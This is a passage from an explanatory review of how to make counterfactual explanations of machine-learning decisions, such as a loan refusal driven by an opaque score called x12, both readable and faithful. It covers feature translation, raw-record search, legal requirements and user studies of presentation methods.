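|---|---|
| One-hot coding | The original category |
| Standardising | The value in its original units |
| Leaving a feature out of the model | "Any" |
| Sorting a number into a bin | The bin and its limits |
| Merging categories | The merged category and a list of what it covers |

If a conversion is impossible, as it is for component scores, Pyreal skips it or stops there, so Ana would still see "x12".

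A search that changes one-hot features separately might mark an applicant as both employed and self-employed, which matches no category that could be shown to readers. Pyreal avoids this by running the explanation algorithm on an earlier version of the data, where employment is still a single feature with one value. It applies the one-hot encoding only to get a prediction from the model.

Rounding can also make a correct example false, since the closest counterfactual is usually just past a threshold. Suppose a model approves incomes above £3,020 and the lender rounds to the nearest £100 in its letter. The applicant reads that £3,000 would have been enough, which is false. The lender should run the rounded example through the model before sending it.

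Placeholder values need a label that readers can understand. For an applicant who has never missed a payment, the lender can display "no missed payment on record" instead of m = 999. Changing the label doesn't affect which neighbours are chosen, so the distance formula also has to treat "never" as a separate category. Otherwise, with a spread of 12 months, the placeholder puts such an applicant about 83 spreads away from Ana, however similar the rest of the file is.

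Zytek and colleagues tested the conversions on 94 people, using charts of feature contributions rather than examples. People without a background in property or data rated the converted charts 3.06 out of 5 for usefulness and the unconverted ones 2.40. One participant asked what −0.58 bedrooms meant. People with more data experience slightly preferred the unconverted charts (3.01 against 2.73), and people who had worked in property rated the two about the same.

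In a second study, 12 people with little machine-learning experience saw both versions side by side and chose the converted one in 110 of 120 comparisons. As in Rossberg and colleagues' study of understandable features, the preference was much clearer when people could compare versions.

The comments may matter more than the ratings. Participants with little data experience questioned the model's logic seven times after seeing converted charts and only once after seeing unconverted ones. One thought median income had too much influence on the predicted price, an objection that is hard to raise without knowing what the feature is. The study didn't test whether participants could predict the model's output or make better decisions.

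Translating features adds a modest amount of computing time. Feature contributions took up to 87% longer to produce with conversion than without it, but similar examples took only slightly longer. Developers also have to write a reverse conversion for every unusual step the software doesn't already cover.

### Sorting numbers into familiar categories

Some numbers are easier to understand as categories. The equal-width elevation bins in the Roosevelt National Forest data don't correspond to anything in nature. Zytek and colleagues suggest using Colorado's ecological zones instead, which would classify the patch at 3,179 metres as "subalpine".

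The drawback is that the model's thresholds may not match the categories. Another patch in their table, at 3,123 metres, is also subalpine. If a tree splits between the two heights, a counterfactual could change the decision without changing the category, and the reader would see no difference.

Warren, Smyth and Keane (2022), in *“Better” Counterfactuals, Ones People Can Understand*, designed a method for turning numbers into categories because people in the SafeLimit experiment learned from categories but not from numbers. They first checked whether they could simply pick counterfactuals that change a category, and found that most datasets have very few. In German Credit, which has 1,000 cases and 13 categorical features out of 20, they found only three counterfactuals that changed at most three features, at least one of them categorical.

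Their method therefore adds labels after the search:

1. Find 20 pairs of past cases near the query case. The two cases in each pair received different decisions and differ in only a few features.
2. For each pair, copy the values that differ from the case with the desired decision into the query case. This gives 20 candidate counterfactuals.
3. Replace each changed number with a word.
4. Show the candidate with the fewest changes.

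They tried two ways of choosing the words. In the global version, a value is "high" if it is above the dataset's median and "low" otherwise. In the local version, it is "higher" or "lower" than the query case's value. In their example, a woman who weighs 90 kg and drank for one hour is over the alcohol limit, but she would be under it if she weighed 100 kg and drank for an hour and a half. In the local version, these changes are described as a higher weight and a longer drinking time.

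The global version often hides a change by giving both values the same label. The median weight is 94 kg, so 100 kg and 115 kg are both "high". When Warren and colleagues required every change to remain visible after relabelling, the method could explain only about 39% of cases, averaged over seven datasets. Requiring just one visible change raised this to about 80%, but the other changes might then have to be given as numbers.

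The local version doesn't have this problem. If several candidates change equally few features, it picks the one whose directions of change agree best with those of the other candidates. For example, if weight is higher in 15 of the 20 candidates and lower in 5, "higher" scores 0.75 and "lower" scores 0.25.

The researchers also measured each counterfactual's distance from the query case as a multiple of the usual distance between real cases with different decisions.

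| Method | Relative distance |
|---|---|
| Closest candidate, numbers unchanged | 0.93 |
| Fewest changes, numbers unchanged | 0.96 |
| Local labels | 0.99 |
| Global labels | 1.05 |

Warren and colleagues conclude that local labels add little distance between a case and its counterfactual, and that easier reading should make up for it. But they didn't test the labels on readers. People may not learn from "higher weight", which is a number with the amount removed, in the same way they learn from everyday categories such as gender or a full stomach.

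Ana would learn from local labels that a higher x12 is better, but not how much higher it needs to be. At 0.33, the forest would still refuse her. Global labels could change which reason she sees. If the median x12 is 0.40, both 0.31 and 0.36 count as "low", so the method discards the x12 counterfactual and may show her one about debt instead. With a median of 0.34, x12 would stay in the explanation, even though the forest is the same.

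The lender could avoid this by setting the category limits at the model's thresholds. Ana's forest has only one threshold for x12, so "too low" could mean 0.35 or less. A forest of a hundred deep trees would produce far too many categories.

### Keeping linked features consistent

Suppose Ana earns £2,500 a month and pays £1,000 towards debts, so r is 0.40. The lender also looks up how x12 is calculated. Assume now that x12 rises with the amount of money moving through the account, including debt payments, instead of following the overdraft formula used earlier. Each extra £100 of payments raises x12 by 0.02. The lender now calculates both features without rounding.

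As long as her income stays the same, the two features are tied together:

x12 = 0.11 + 0.5r

The lender can give this equation to an exact solver as a constraint. The solver then rules out the earlier answer, in which x12 is 0.36 and everything else is unchanged. An x12 of 0.36 requires payments of £1,250, and r would stay at 0.40 only if Ana's income also rose to £3,125. The seemingly tiny change to one feature would therefore require both her income and her debt payments to rise by 25%.

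If income can change too, r is one unknown divided by another, which linear solvers can't handle directly. But the trees only compare r with thresholds, and "r at most 0.30" means the same as "payments at most 0.30 × income", which is linear. The developer can therefore rewrite each split in terms of payments and income and still get a provably closest answer.

Finding the links between features takes the most work. With 20 features there are 190 pairs to consider, and some links involve three or more features. Formulas are easy to find because they are in the developer's code. Links between people's circumstances are harder because nobody has written them down, for example that a new job usually resets the length of employment. A constraint for such a link requires an assumption about cause and effect, which may be wrong for the applicant in question.

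Borrowing values from real cases takes less work. Warren and colleagues argue that such methods capture the dependencies in the data without anyone having to specify them. This works only partly, because the counterfactual combines values from two people. If it takes a debt ratio from another applicant and keeps Ana's income and payments, the ratio no longer matches them.

### Searching over the raw record

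The lender can avoid most of these constraints by changing the raw record and recomputing the features each time. If z is Ana's record and g is the code that turns a record into features, the problem becomes:

minimise d(z, z′) subject to f(g(z′)) = approve

The program generates a changed record z′, computes r, m and x12 from it, and runs the forest. Features computed from the same entries are always consistent with each other because g updates them all together. The answer is also given in pounds and months.

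Here is what happens when only Ana's debt payments change, in steps of £10.

| Monthly payments | r | x12 | Trees that approve | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| £750 | 0.300 | 0.260 | 1 and 3 | approved |
| £760 | 0.304 | 0.262 | 1 | refused |
| £1,000 (now) | 0.400 | 0.310 | none | refused |
| £1,200 | 0.480 | 0.350 | none | refused |
| £1,210 | 0.484 | 0.352 | 2 and 3 | approved |

Ana can get the loan by lowering her debt repayments by £250 or raising them by £210. The search returns the second change because it is smaller. In effect, the lender would be telling her to take on another debt and spend 48% of her income on repayments.

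This rule is perverse, but it accurately describes what the forest and the feature code do together. The forest favours a lower debt ratio, a longer time since the last missed payment and a higher x12. Each of these directions looks reasonable, so a developer who tested the features one at a time would find nothing wrong. The problem comes from the formula for x12, which counts debt payments as healthy activity.

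Translation reveals the rule but doesn't fix it. The lender could restrict the search so that payments can only fall, and it would then return £750. That is much better advice for Ana, but the forest would still approve people for owing more. The developer needs to see the £1,210 result, and Ana has a fair claim to see it too if she wants to contest the refusal.

Changing other entries gives her more options. With payments of £1,000, she would need an income of at least £3,334 to bring r down to 0.30. She could also cut her payments to £875 and go six more months without missing one. To rank these options, the lender has to decide how many pounds to treat as equal to one month, so the choice of distance is as debatable here as it was for features.

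A larger record makes the search harder. A year of bank transactions might have 1,200 entries, and few people would find it useful to learn that buying groceries on a different day would have changed the decision. The lender would probably search over a short list of possible actions instead, such as paying off a loan or avoiding overdrafts. Exact solvers can still handle features computed as ratios or weighted sums, but more complicated feature code may require trial and error, which can't prove that the counterfactual it finds is the closest one. If the code takes a tenth of a second per record, trying 10,000 records one after another takes about 17 minutes.

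Existing software covers parts of this. Pyreal can use an earlier version of the data, which amounts to a raw-record search through the last few steps of preparation. In a study of charity mailings, Fernández-Loría and colleagues searched across a whole decision system, which multiplied one boosted model's prediction of whether a household would donate by another's prediction of how much. They changed the inputs and checked the final decision, so having two models didn't matter. The inputs were still prepared features, such as the percentage of veterans in an area, but the same approach works when the system also includes the code that computes the features.

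Raw data values are sometimes harder to read than values computed from them. In the Pyreal paper, a house's location starts as a latitude of 37.7 and a longitude of −122.5. The software has to compute the neighbourhood's name, which means much more to a buyer.

### When readable wording hides the reason

To avoid this work, a lender may leave x12 out of the explanation or give it a friendlier name. Leaving it out is sometimes harmless. At an r of 0.30, Trees 1 and 3 approve Ana whatever her x12 is, so "you would have been approved with payments of £750" is true even though it doesn't mention the score. But if the lender deletes the x12 column from the comparison with Cara, Ana sees two nearly identical applicants and no reason for the different decisions.

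Merging features can hide even more. Zytek and colleagues describe an imaginary model that rates Black defendants as more likely to reoffend. A developer could merge race into a broad feature called "socioeconomic factors". That name is easy to understand and not false, but readers would never learn from it that race itself raised the score.

A lender can catch many bad names by changing whatever the name refers to in the raw record, recomputing the feature and checking that it moves as a reader would expect. For example, an extra £210 of debt payments raises x12 by 0.042. Readers would expect it to lower a feature called "financial health", so that name fails the test.

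Language models make renaming features much easier, since a lender can ask one to turn the two versions of Ana's file into a friendly letter. In *Explingo* (2024), Zytek, Pidò and colleagues used one language model to write short texts from feature contributions and another to grade them for accuracy, completeness, fluency and conciseness. The texts scored well, especially when the first model was given a few good examples.

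A letter is accurate in this sense if it agrees with the explanation its writer received. If that explanation is "x12 from 0.31 to 0.36" and x12 is not defined, an accurate letter can do little more than repeat it. A more fluent letter might tell Ana that her credit score was slightly too low, but that would be a guess.

Supplying the definition removes that problem but may create another, because advice to pay more towards debts looks like a mistake and a language model could easily "correct" it. If the letter told Ana to pay £210 less instead of £210 more, her payments would fall to £790, her r would be 0.316, and only Tree 1 would approve. She would be refused again after following the letter exactly. The lender can detect such errors by entering the letter's numbers into her record and running the forest again. This check won't detect an invented reason that comes without a number, so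 someone still has to compare the wording with the feature's definition.

### What the law requires

European law requires explanations to be both readable and faithful. The main judgment is *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), in which the Court of Justice of the European Union interpreted the EU's data protection law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). A mobile phone operator had refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment. The assessment company gave her an explanation that was easy to read but didn't fit the refusal. It told her that it had weighted certain data about her equally, and the score it sent her suggested very good credit.

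The Court held that people subject to such automated decisions have a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to their data. The explanation must be concise and intelligible, so neither a complex formula nor a description of every step is enough. For credit profiles like this one, the Court added that a national court could accept an account of how far different personal data would have changed the result, which is close to a counterfactual example.

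The judgment doesn't discuss computed features. "x12 of 0.36 instead of 0.31" describes what the forest applied, but it is hardly intelligible to Ana. An example in pounds seems to fit the Court's test better, provided it comes from the real feature code. A lender also can't refuse to explain the decision simply because the formula for x12 is a trade secret. It has to give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much Ana may see.

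US rules put more weight on accuracy than on clarity. Regulation B implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, the federal law against discrimination in lending. Under *Comment for 1002.9*, part of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official commentary on the regulation, a lender must disclose the actual reasons for a refusal even if the applicant can't see how they relate to creditworthiness. The commentary gives "age of automobile" as an example. The lender needn't explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so it can write "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence".

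If x12 was a principal reason for Ana's refusal, the lender can't leave it out just because she won't see its relevance. The code alone would hardly count as an accurate description. "Account activity score" might, but Ana still wouldn't know whether her score was too high or too low.

These duties remain in the commentary, although the surrounding guidance and regulation have changed. The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* lists two circulars on refusal notices that the agency withdrew on 12 May 2025, including one about decisions by complex algorithms. The agency then amended Regulation B with effect from 21 July 2026. *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*, a summary by the law firm Cooley, describes three changes, which concern discrimination claims, the discouragement of applicants and special-purpose credit programmes, not refusal notices. Rouzer (2026) reports in *Trump Administration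 Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* that two organisations sued over the amendments on 29 October.

Colorado will go further from 1 January 2027. Banks there will have to show customers all the data that AI used to deny them a loan and give them a way to correct mistakes, according to *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* (Crosman, 2026). A printout of feature values would be of little use for that. To correct x12, Ana would need to see the payments behind it.

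### Retraining on meaningful features

The lender can also retrain the forest without the obscure feature. Zytek and colleagues warn that this may reduce accuracy but give no figures. In the smoking and diagnosis-code studies described earlier, clearer features predicted about as well as obscure ones. But neither study involved loans, and the smoking data suggest that discarding many features at once could make a lender's model much less accurate. It would be sensible to train both versions on the same past loans and compare them on more recent ones.

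Removing x12 can change decisions and applicants' options as well as accuracy. Suppose retraining removes the splits on x12 from Ana's forest and keeps the rest. Tree 1 then approves if r is at most 0.35, Tree 2 if m is above 12, and Tree 3 if r is at most 0.30. Paying more towards debts no longer helps anyone, and both of Ana's remaining options use features she understands. But all three trees now refuse Cara, who got her loan only because of x12. If people like her usually repay, the lender loses good customers, and those customers miss out on loans they could have afforded.

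One compromise is to replace x12 with the quantities it combines, give each a plain name and leave out the debt payments. The trees could then use whatever in the account history predicts repayment. Cara might keep her loan, and Ana's counterfactual might refer to transfers into savings instead of a code. Explanations would probably get longer, since several features, some of them linked, would replace one score.

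## Choosing and presenting examples so that readers can compare them

A lender can change which examples it shows, or how it lays them out, without changing its forest or its features. Researchers have tested several ways of doing this, nearly always with features or images that people can understand. Each method has to be judged separately on whether it would help Ana with x12.

### Side-by-side tables

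The most common layout is a table with the two cases side by side. Liedeker and colleagues showed participants their counterfactuals this way, with the changed features highlighted and a short description. The table below does the same for Ana and Cara and adds a column for the effect of each difference. To fill in that column, the lender gives Ana one of Cara's values at a time and reruns the forest.

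| Feature | Ana | Cara | Difference | Approving trees if Ana had Cara's value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| r | 0.40 | 0.39 | −0.01 | 0 |
| m | 7 | 8 | +1 | 0 |
| **x12** | **0.31** | **0.36** | **+0.05** | **2** |

The last column shows Ana that only x12 mattered, which she couldn't tell from the three small differences alone. Filling it in takes just three extra runs of the model, so there is little reason to leave it out.

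She still doesn't know what x12 measures or how to raise it. If the lender added that 0.05 is a tenth of the feature's spread, she would learn only that the gap is small. Salimi, Wiratunga and Corsar (2025) warn that a fixed list of numerical changes can overwhelm or confuse people who have no further context and can't ask questions.

### Similarity tables and opposite cases

In 2023, Gates, Leake and Wilkerson, in *Cases are King*, compared four ways of presenting a past case. Their system predicted whether someone leaving a pub was over the alcohol limit for driving by finding the most similar of 85 recorded drinkers. The 89 participants rated 12 predictions each. They saw one of these layouts each time:

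- the nearest past case alone
- the nearest case and a table of its similarities and differences
- the nearest case and the same information in sentences
- the nearest case and the nearest unlike neighbour

The researchers expected all three additions to raise the ratings, but people found the layout with the nearest unlike neighbour less convincing than the nearest case alone, and trusted the system less. On a five-point scale, the similarity table scored about 0.3 to 0.4 points higher than that layout, but not significantly higher than the nearest case alone. The paper calls the table helpful, but this is true only in comparison with the worst layout.

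Lower ratings aren't necessarily bad, because an opposite case that makes people doubt a wrong prediction is useful even if they like it less. About half of the 12 predictions were wrong, and participants weren't told which. The paper doesn't report whether the unlike neighbour lowered ratings mainly for the wrong predictions, so we can't tell whether it helped in this way. Gates and colleagues mention an earlier study by Doyle and colleagues, in which people found opposite cases useful when they already thought a recommendation was wrong.

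Gates and colleagues suspect that participants didn't need the similarity table because they could already judge how alike two drinkers were. They expect such tables to matter more in complex fields. But an ordinary similarity table could make things worse for Ana. She differs from Cara by 0.10 spreads on r, 0.08 on m and 0.10 on x12, so a program that classifies features by gap size would list all three as similarities, including the one that decided the loan.

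### Adjusting a past case step by step

Property valuers use neighbours that aren't quite similar by taking the known price of one, called a comparable, and adjusting it for each difference between the two houses. Suppose a comparable is worth $500,000, and the house being valued is 500 square feet larger but three miles further from downtown. At $20,000 per thousand square feet and −$5,000 per mile, the adjustments are +$10,000 and −$15,000, so the estimate is $495,000.

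*Comparables XAI* (Zhang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) uses this idea to explain a model's predictions. The numbers above come from the paper, which drops a minus sign and arrives at $505,000. With fixed rates, every extra mile changes the price by the same amount, which may not be how the model works. The paper's method, trace adjustments, therefore changes the comparable into the query case through a series of made-up houses and takes each price change from the model's predictions.

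The path from one house to the other consists of straight segments. Within a segment, the estimated price is w·x + b, where x is the list of feature values, w holds a rate for each feature and b is a constant. A program adjusts the rates and the turning points to minimise a weighted sum of five penalties, one for each criterion of a good path:

L = λ_F L_F + λ_S L_S + λ_D L_D + λ_M L_M + λ_E L_E

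| Criterion | Aim | What the program penalises | Weight λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness (F) | Estimates match the model's predictions | The gap between the two | 1 |
| Sparsity (S) | Few features change in each step | The total size of the feature changes | 10 |
| Disjointness (D) | Each feature changes only once | The highest number of changes to any one feature | 10 |
| Monotonicity (M) | Features and price don't reverse direction | Reversals | 1 |
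| Evenness (E) | Steps change the price by similar amounts | Variation in the price changes | 1 |

The last four criteria make the path easier to follow but less faithful. Zhang and colleagues chose the weights by increasing each one and checking how much less faithful the path became.

One of their illustrations starts from a house that sold for $600,000.

| Step | Change | Adjustment | Adjusted price |
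|---|---|---|---|
| Start | None | | $600,000 |
| 1 | Living area from 1,180 to 910 square feet | −$76,800 | $523,200 |
| 2 | Condition from 3 to 4 | +$2,800 | $525,900 |
| 3 | Distance to downtown from 2.39 to 2.34 miles | +$44,800 | $570,700 |

A second comparable goes from $710,000 to $662,300. The average of the two adjusted prices, weighted by similarity, gives an estimate of $620,200.

In step 3, moving the house 80 metres closer to downtown adds $44,800, sixteen times as much as improving its condition. The table makes this easy to spot, and anyone who has looked for a house can see that it needs explaining.

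The adjustments in this illustration don't match the model closely, though. The model's estimates are $630,000 for the second comparable and $504,600 for the query house, a drop of $125,400, but the adjustments total a drop of only $47,700. A reader who took the adjustments as a full explanation of the model's estimates would miss more than half of the difference.

### What users did with the adjustments

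Zhang and colleagues first watched 25 students estimate prices, salaries or energy use while thinking aloud. Students who saw only unadjusted comparables often relied on the closest one or two. Students who saw trace adjustments liked considering one change at a time, and they felt more confident because the adjusted prices of different comparables were close together. But three called the display overwhelming, and one of them said there was "too much information to look at". Students typically kept the adjustment steps hidden, including one who was convinced after a few practice cases and then felt too lazy to open them.

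The main experiment had 330 participants, who estimated either house prices or salaries. Each person saw one of four displays: comparables alone, comparables with a regression formula, fixed-rate adjustments, or trace adjustments. They gave a range they were 90% sure contained the true value. People with trace adjustments made significantly smaller errors and gave narrower ranges than the other groups. Accuracy improved from one comparable to two, but declined from three to four. The groups hardly differed in how helpful or easy to use they found the displays.

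This is good evidence that the adjustments help people estimate prices, but weaker evidence that they help people understand a model, because the researchers scored answers against the true value rather than the model's prediction. The screen also showed the adjusted prices and an overall estimate, so people could have improved their answers by copying one of these figures. One student in the first study did roughly that, after checking that the adjustments went in a sensible direction. A group that saw the final adjusted prices without the steps would have shown how much the steps contributed.

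In interviews, five property professionals said they liked changing one feature at a time, which matches how they work. One objected that the in-between houses have no market price, so building each adjustment on the last might add uncertainty.

Participants in the main experiment had only six features to consider, all familiar. For house prices, the researchers replaced latitude and longitude with the distance to downtown. They left energy use out of the main experiment because people in a pilot study struggled to picture it clearly. They also built a display for predicting how cancer cells respond to drugs, but didn't test it on users. One of its steps changes the "screen medium" from RPMI to D/F12 and adds 2.5 micromolar to the result. A cell biologist might be able to judge that step, but most people would know as little about it as Ana does about x12.

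### From Cara to Ana

Zhang and colleagues suggest applying the method to yes-or-no decisions by tracing the probability of one answer. For Ana's forest, we can instead count the trees that output "approve" as we change Cara's file into Ana's.

| Step | Change | Approving trees |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Cara's file | 2 |
| 1 | r from 0.39 to 0.40 | 2 |
| 2 | m from 8 to 7 | 2 |
| 3 | x12 from 0.36 to 0.31 | 0 |

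As in the side-by-side table, x12 accounts for the whole difference. The steps can't be even, because both votes disappear at a single threshold. Spreading the loss over several steps would make the path easier to accept but false. Anyone would find the $44,800 for 80 metres suspicious, but Ana can't tell whether losing two votes over a difference of 0.05 in x12 is reasonable.

The order in which we change the features can also affect the explanation. Suppose we compare Ana with an applicant whom all three trees approve and who has an r of 0.30, an m of 13 and an x12 of 0.36. The table shows how many approval votes this applicant loses with each change as we replace their values with Ana's.

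| Order of changes | r | m | x12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| x12, then r, then m | −2 | −1 | 0 |
| r, then m, then x12 | −1 | 0 | −2 |

The feature x12 appears irrelevant in the first order but accounts for the largest loss of votes in the second, even though both paths follow the forest exactly and change each feature once. A lender that preferred not to discuss x12 could change it first, so the lender should either fix the order in advance or show several orders.

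Showing several orders would add to the overload that some of the students complained about. In *Interactivity x Explainability*, a 2025 study of explanations for image recognition, participants complained similarly about counterfactuals, partly because there were 64 possible edited images to explore. The study also found that letting people filter how much they saw made explanations less overwhelming. The obvious filter for a lender would hide every step that leaves the vote unchanged. On the path from Cara to Ana, that would remove r and m and leave only x12.

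### Ranges instead of single values

A counterfactual usually gives one new value for each changed feature. An interval counterfactual gives a range for each, and any combination of values within the ranges should produce the desired result. Ana might see "x12 above 0.35" instead of "x12 = 0.36".

In *Improving understanding and trust in AI*, Röber and colleagues tested interval counterfactuals, which give ranges of values, on 236 people. A random forest predicted Dutch house prices from ten features, such as living area, number of bathrooms and year of construction. Participants got either no explanation, feature importance scores, single-value counterfactuals or interval counterfactuals. Both kinds of counterfactual described how the house would have to change for the predicted price to fall by €50,000.

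The experiment had three parts. In the first, people saw the model's prediction and the explanation while estimating the prices of 20 houses. In the second, they saw 20 houses without either and estimated both the price and the model's prediction. In the third, they chose whether to use their own estimate or the model's for each of 30 houses, and the researchers hid three of the ten features for half of these houses.

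| Task | Interval counterfactuals compared with no explanation |
|---|---|
| Estimating the price with the model's prediction visible | Smaller errors |
| Estimating the price without it | No significant difference |
| Guessing the model's prediction | No significant difference |
| Choosing whom to rely on, all features visible | Chose the model more often |
| Choosing whom to rely on, three features hidden | No significant difference |

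The ranges helped people use a prediction they could see, but didn't measurably help them work out what the model would predict for another house. Relying on the model was usually sensible, since people tended to make larger errors on their own. But the researchers didn't vary the model's accuracy, so we can't tell whether ranges also help people notice when they shouldn't rely on it.

The paper acknowledges in its discussion that the types of explanation did not differ significantly from each other, but its abstract claims that the results "clearly show the superiority of interval explanations" over the other types. That claim comes from comparing each type separately with no explanation. In the first part, interval counterfactuals significantly reduced the error, by 0.164 on a standardised scale. Single-value counterfactuals reduced it by 0.123, which narrowly missed significance (p = 0.079).

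The experiment doesn't show that explanations with ranges and explanations with single values differ in effect, even though one result is just inside the significance threshold and the other just outside it. The two effects are only 0.041 apart, and the printed figures imply a standard error of about 0.07 for the effect of single values. Ranges may well be better, but Röber and colleagues would need a much larger experiment to show it.

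A range would help Ana somewhat. She would learn from "above 0.35" where the threshold is and that a much higher score would do no harm, and she can't be sure of either from "0.36". She still wouldn't know which account activity to change. The experiment doesn't show how people handle ranges for a feature like that, because the researchers removed the houses' map coordinates, which they thought would mean nothing to participants.

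### More typical neighbours

The closest past case can be a poor example to show someone who wants to check a prediction. If a model misreads a badly written 4 as a 6, the 6s that most resemble it will also be badly written, and the mistake will look reasonable. In *Feature-Guided Neighbor Selection for Non-Expert Evaluation of Model Predictions*, Ford and Keane (2025) propose showing typical examples of the predicted class instead.

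They worked with handwritten digits in Kannada, an Indian script that their participants were unlikely to know, and a neural network that classified them. Their method first finds the regions of the image that matter most for recognising each digit. It then builds a typical image P of the digit by taking the median of every pixel across the training images. Each training image N of the predicted digit gets the score

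loss = ‖M₁ ⊙ (N − P)‖² + … + ‖M₇ ⊙ (N − P)‖²

Here M₁ to M₇ are masks that each keep one important region and blank out the rest, and ⊙ means multiplying pixel by pixel. The three images with the lowest loss become the explanation. The query image doesn't appear in the formula, so unless an earlier step narrows the candidates, every image that the network classifies as a 6 gets the same three examples.

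The researchers asked 98 people to judge 36 classifications, half of them wrong. One group saw ordinary nearest neighbours and the other saw the typical examples.

| Measure | Nearest neighbours | Typical examples |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 65% | 70% |
| Agreement with wrong classifications (1 to 5) | 2.83 | 2.49 |
| Agreement with right classifications (1 to 5) | 4.35 | 4.33 |
| Time per image | 15.7 s | 12.9 s |

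People shown typical examples were faster and better at spotting mistakes, and they were no more suspicious of correct classifications. They didn't find the explanations more helpful or trust the system more. As in several earlier experiments, ratings alone would not have shown the benefit.

Unlike most studies in this field, this one used material that participants didn't know. But people can see that a stroke is missing from a character even if they can't read the script. A row of numbers has no shape to compare, so the result may not apply to features without meaning, such as x12.

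Typical examples could also help Ana. If the typical refused applicant had an x12 of 0.12 and the typical approved one had 0.60, she would learn that approval goes with higher scores and roughly where her 0.31 lies. She can't learn either from Cara's file alone. But typical applicants would also differ from her on r and m, so she couldn't tell that x12 alone was enough to change the decision.

### One target for several cases

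A loan officer who sees many refusals may miss a common pattern if each refusal has a separate counterfactual. In focus groups about a model that predicts udder infections, dairy farmers wanted explanations that showed what similar cows had in common when the model flagged several of them. Warren, Guéret and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining Groups of Instances Counterfactually for XAI*, responded with group counterfactuals, which give similar cases the same target values. For example, Tom, Mary and Joe work 43, 40 and 22 hours a week, and a model predicts that each earns under $50,000. Their separate counterfactuals set targets of 50, 62 and 45 hours, while the group counterfactual sets a target of 50 hours for all three.

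The method has four steps:

1. Take a case and its four nearest neighbours with the same prediction.
2. Find a separate counterfactual for each of the five and note which features change most often.
3. Copy the values of those features from real cases with the other prediction into all five.
4. Keep the values that reverse the prediction for the most cases.

In the experiment, 207 people learned to predict the decisions of a boosted tree ensemble that classified incomes as above or below $50,000. They saw 40 cases with explanations and then judged 40 new ones without them. Accuracy on the new cases was 81.6% after separate counterfactuals and 83.9% after group counterfactuals. Participants in a third condition, who were also told that the person in the case belonged to a group of similar people, reached 83.2%.

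The type of explanation had no significant overall effect (p = 0.84). Warren and colleagues still report "modest but definite improvements", based on a test for a rising trend across separate counterfactuals, group counterfactuals, and group counterfactuals with the hint. But average accuracy was slightly lower with the hint than without it, so it didn't rise at every step. Participants were already right about 80% of the time during training, probably because people already know that education and long hours go with higher pay, so the explanations had little room to improve accuracy.

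Later work has focused on the computation. *Optimal Transport Group Counterfactual Explanations* describes a method that learns one rule for moving every member of a group to its counterfactual. The rule also works for new members, so the lender wouldn't have to repeat the search for each new applicant.

Grouping might add less for x12 than the experiment's design suggests. Warren and colleagues generated the separate counterfactuals with DiCE, whose random search can arbitrarily give similar people different targets. An exact search already gives Ana and Ben the same target, an x12 of 0.36, because both have to cross the same threshold. In a forest with hundreds of thresholds, exact targets would vary more, and a shared target could be useful.

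A loan officer who saw "x12 = 0.36" beside a series of refusals would soon be able to predict many of the forest's decisions, but she could not judge whether the rule makes sense. For example, she could not tell from the repeated target whether the score rises when people pay more towards their debts, as it does in the raw-record example.
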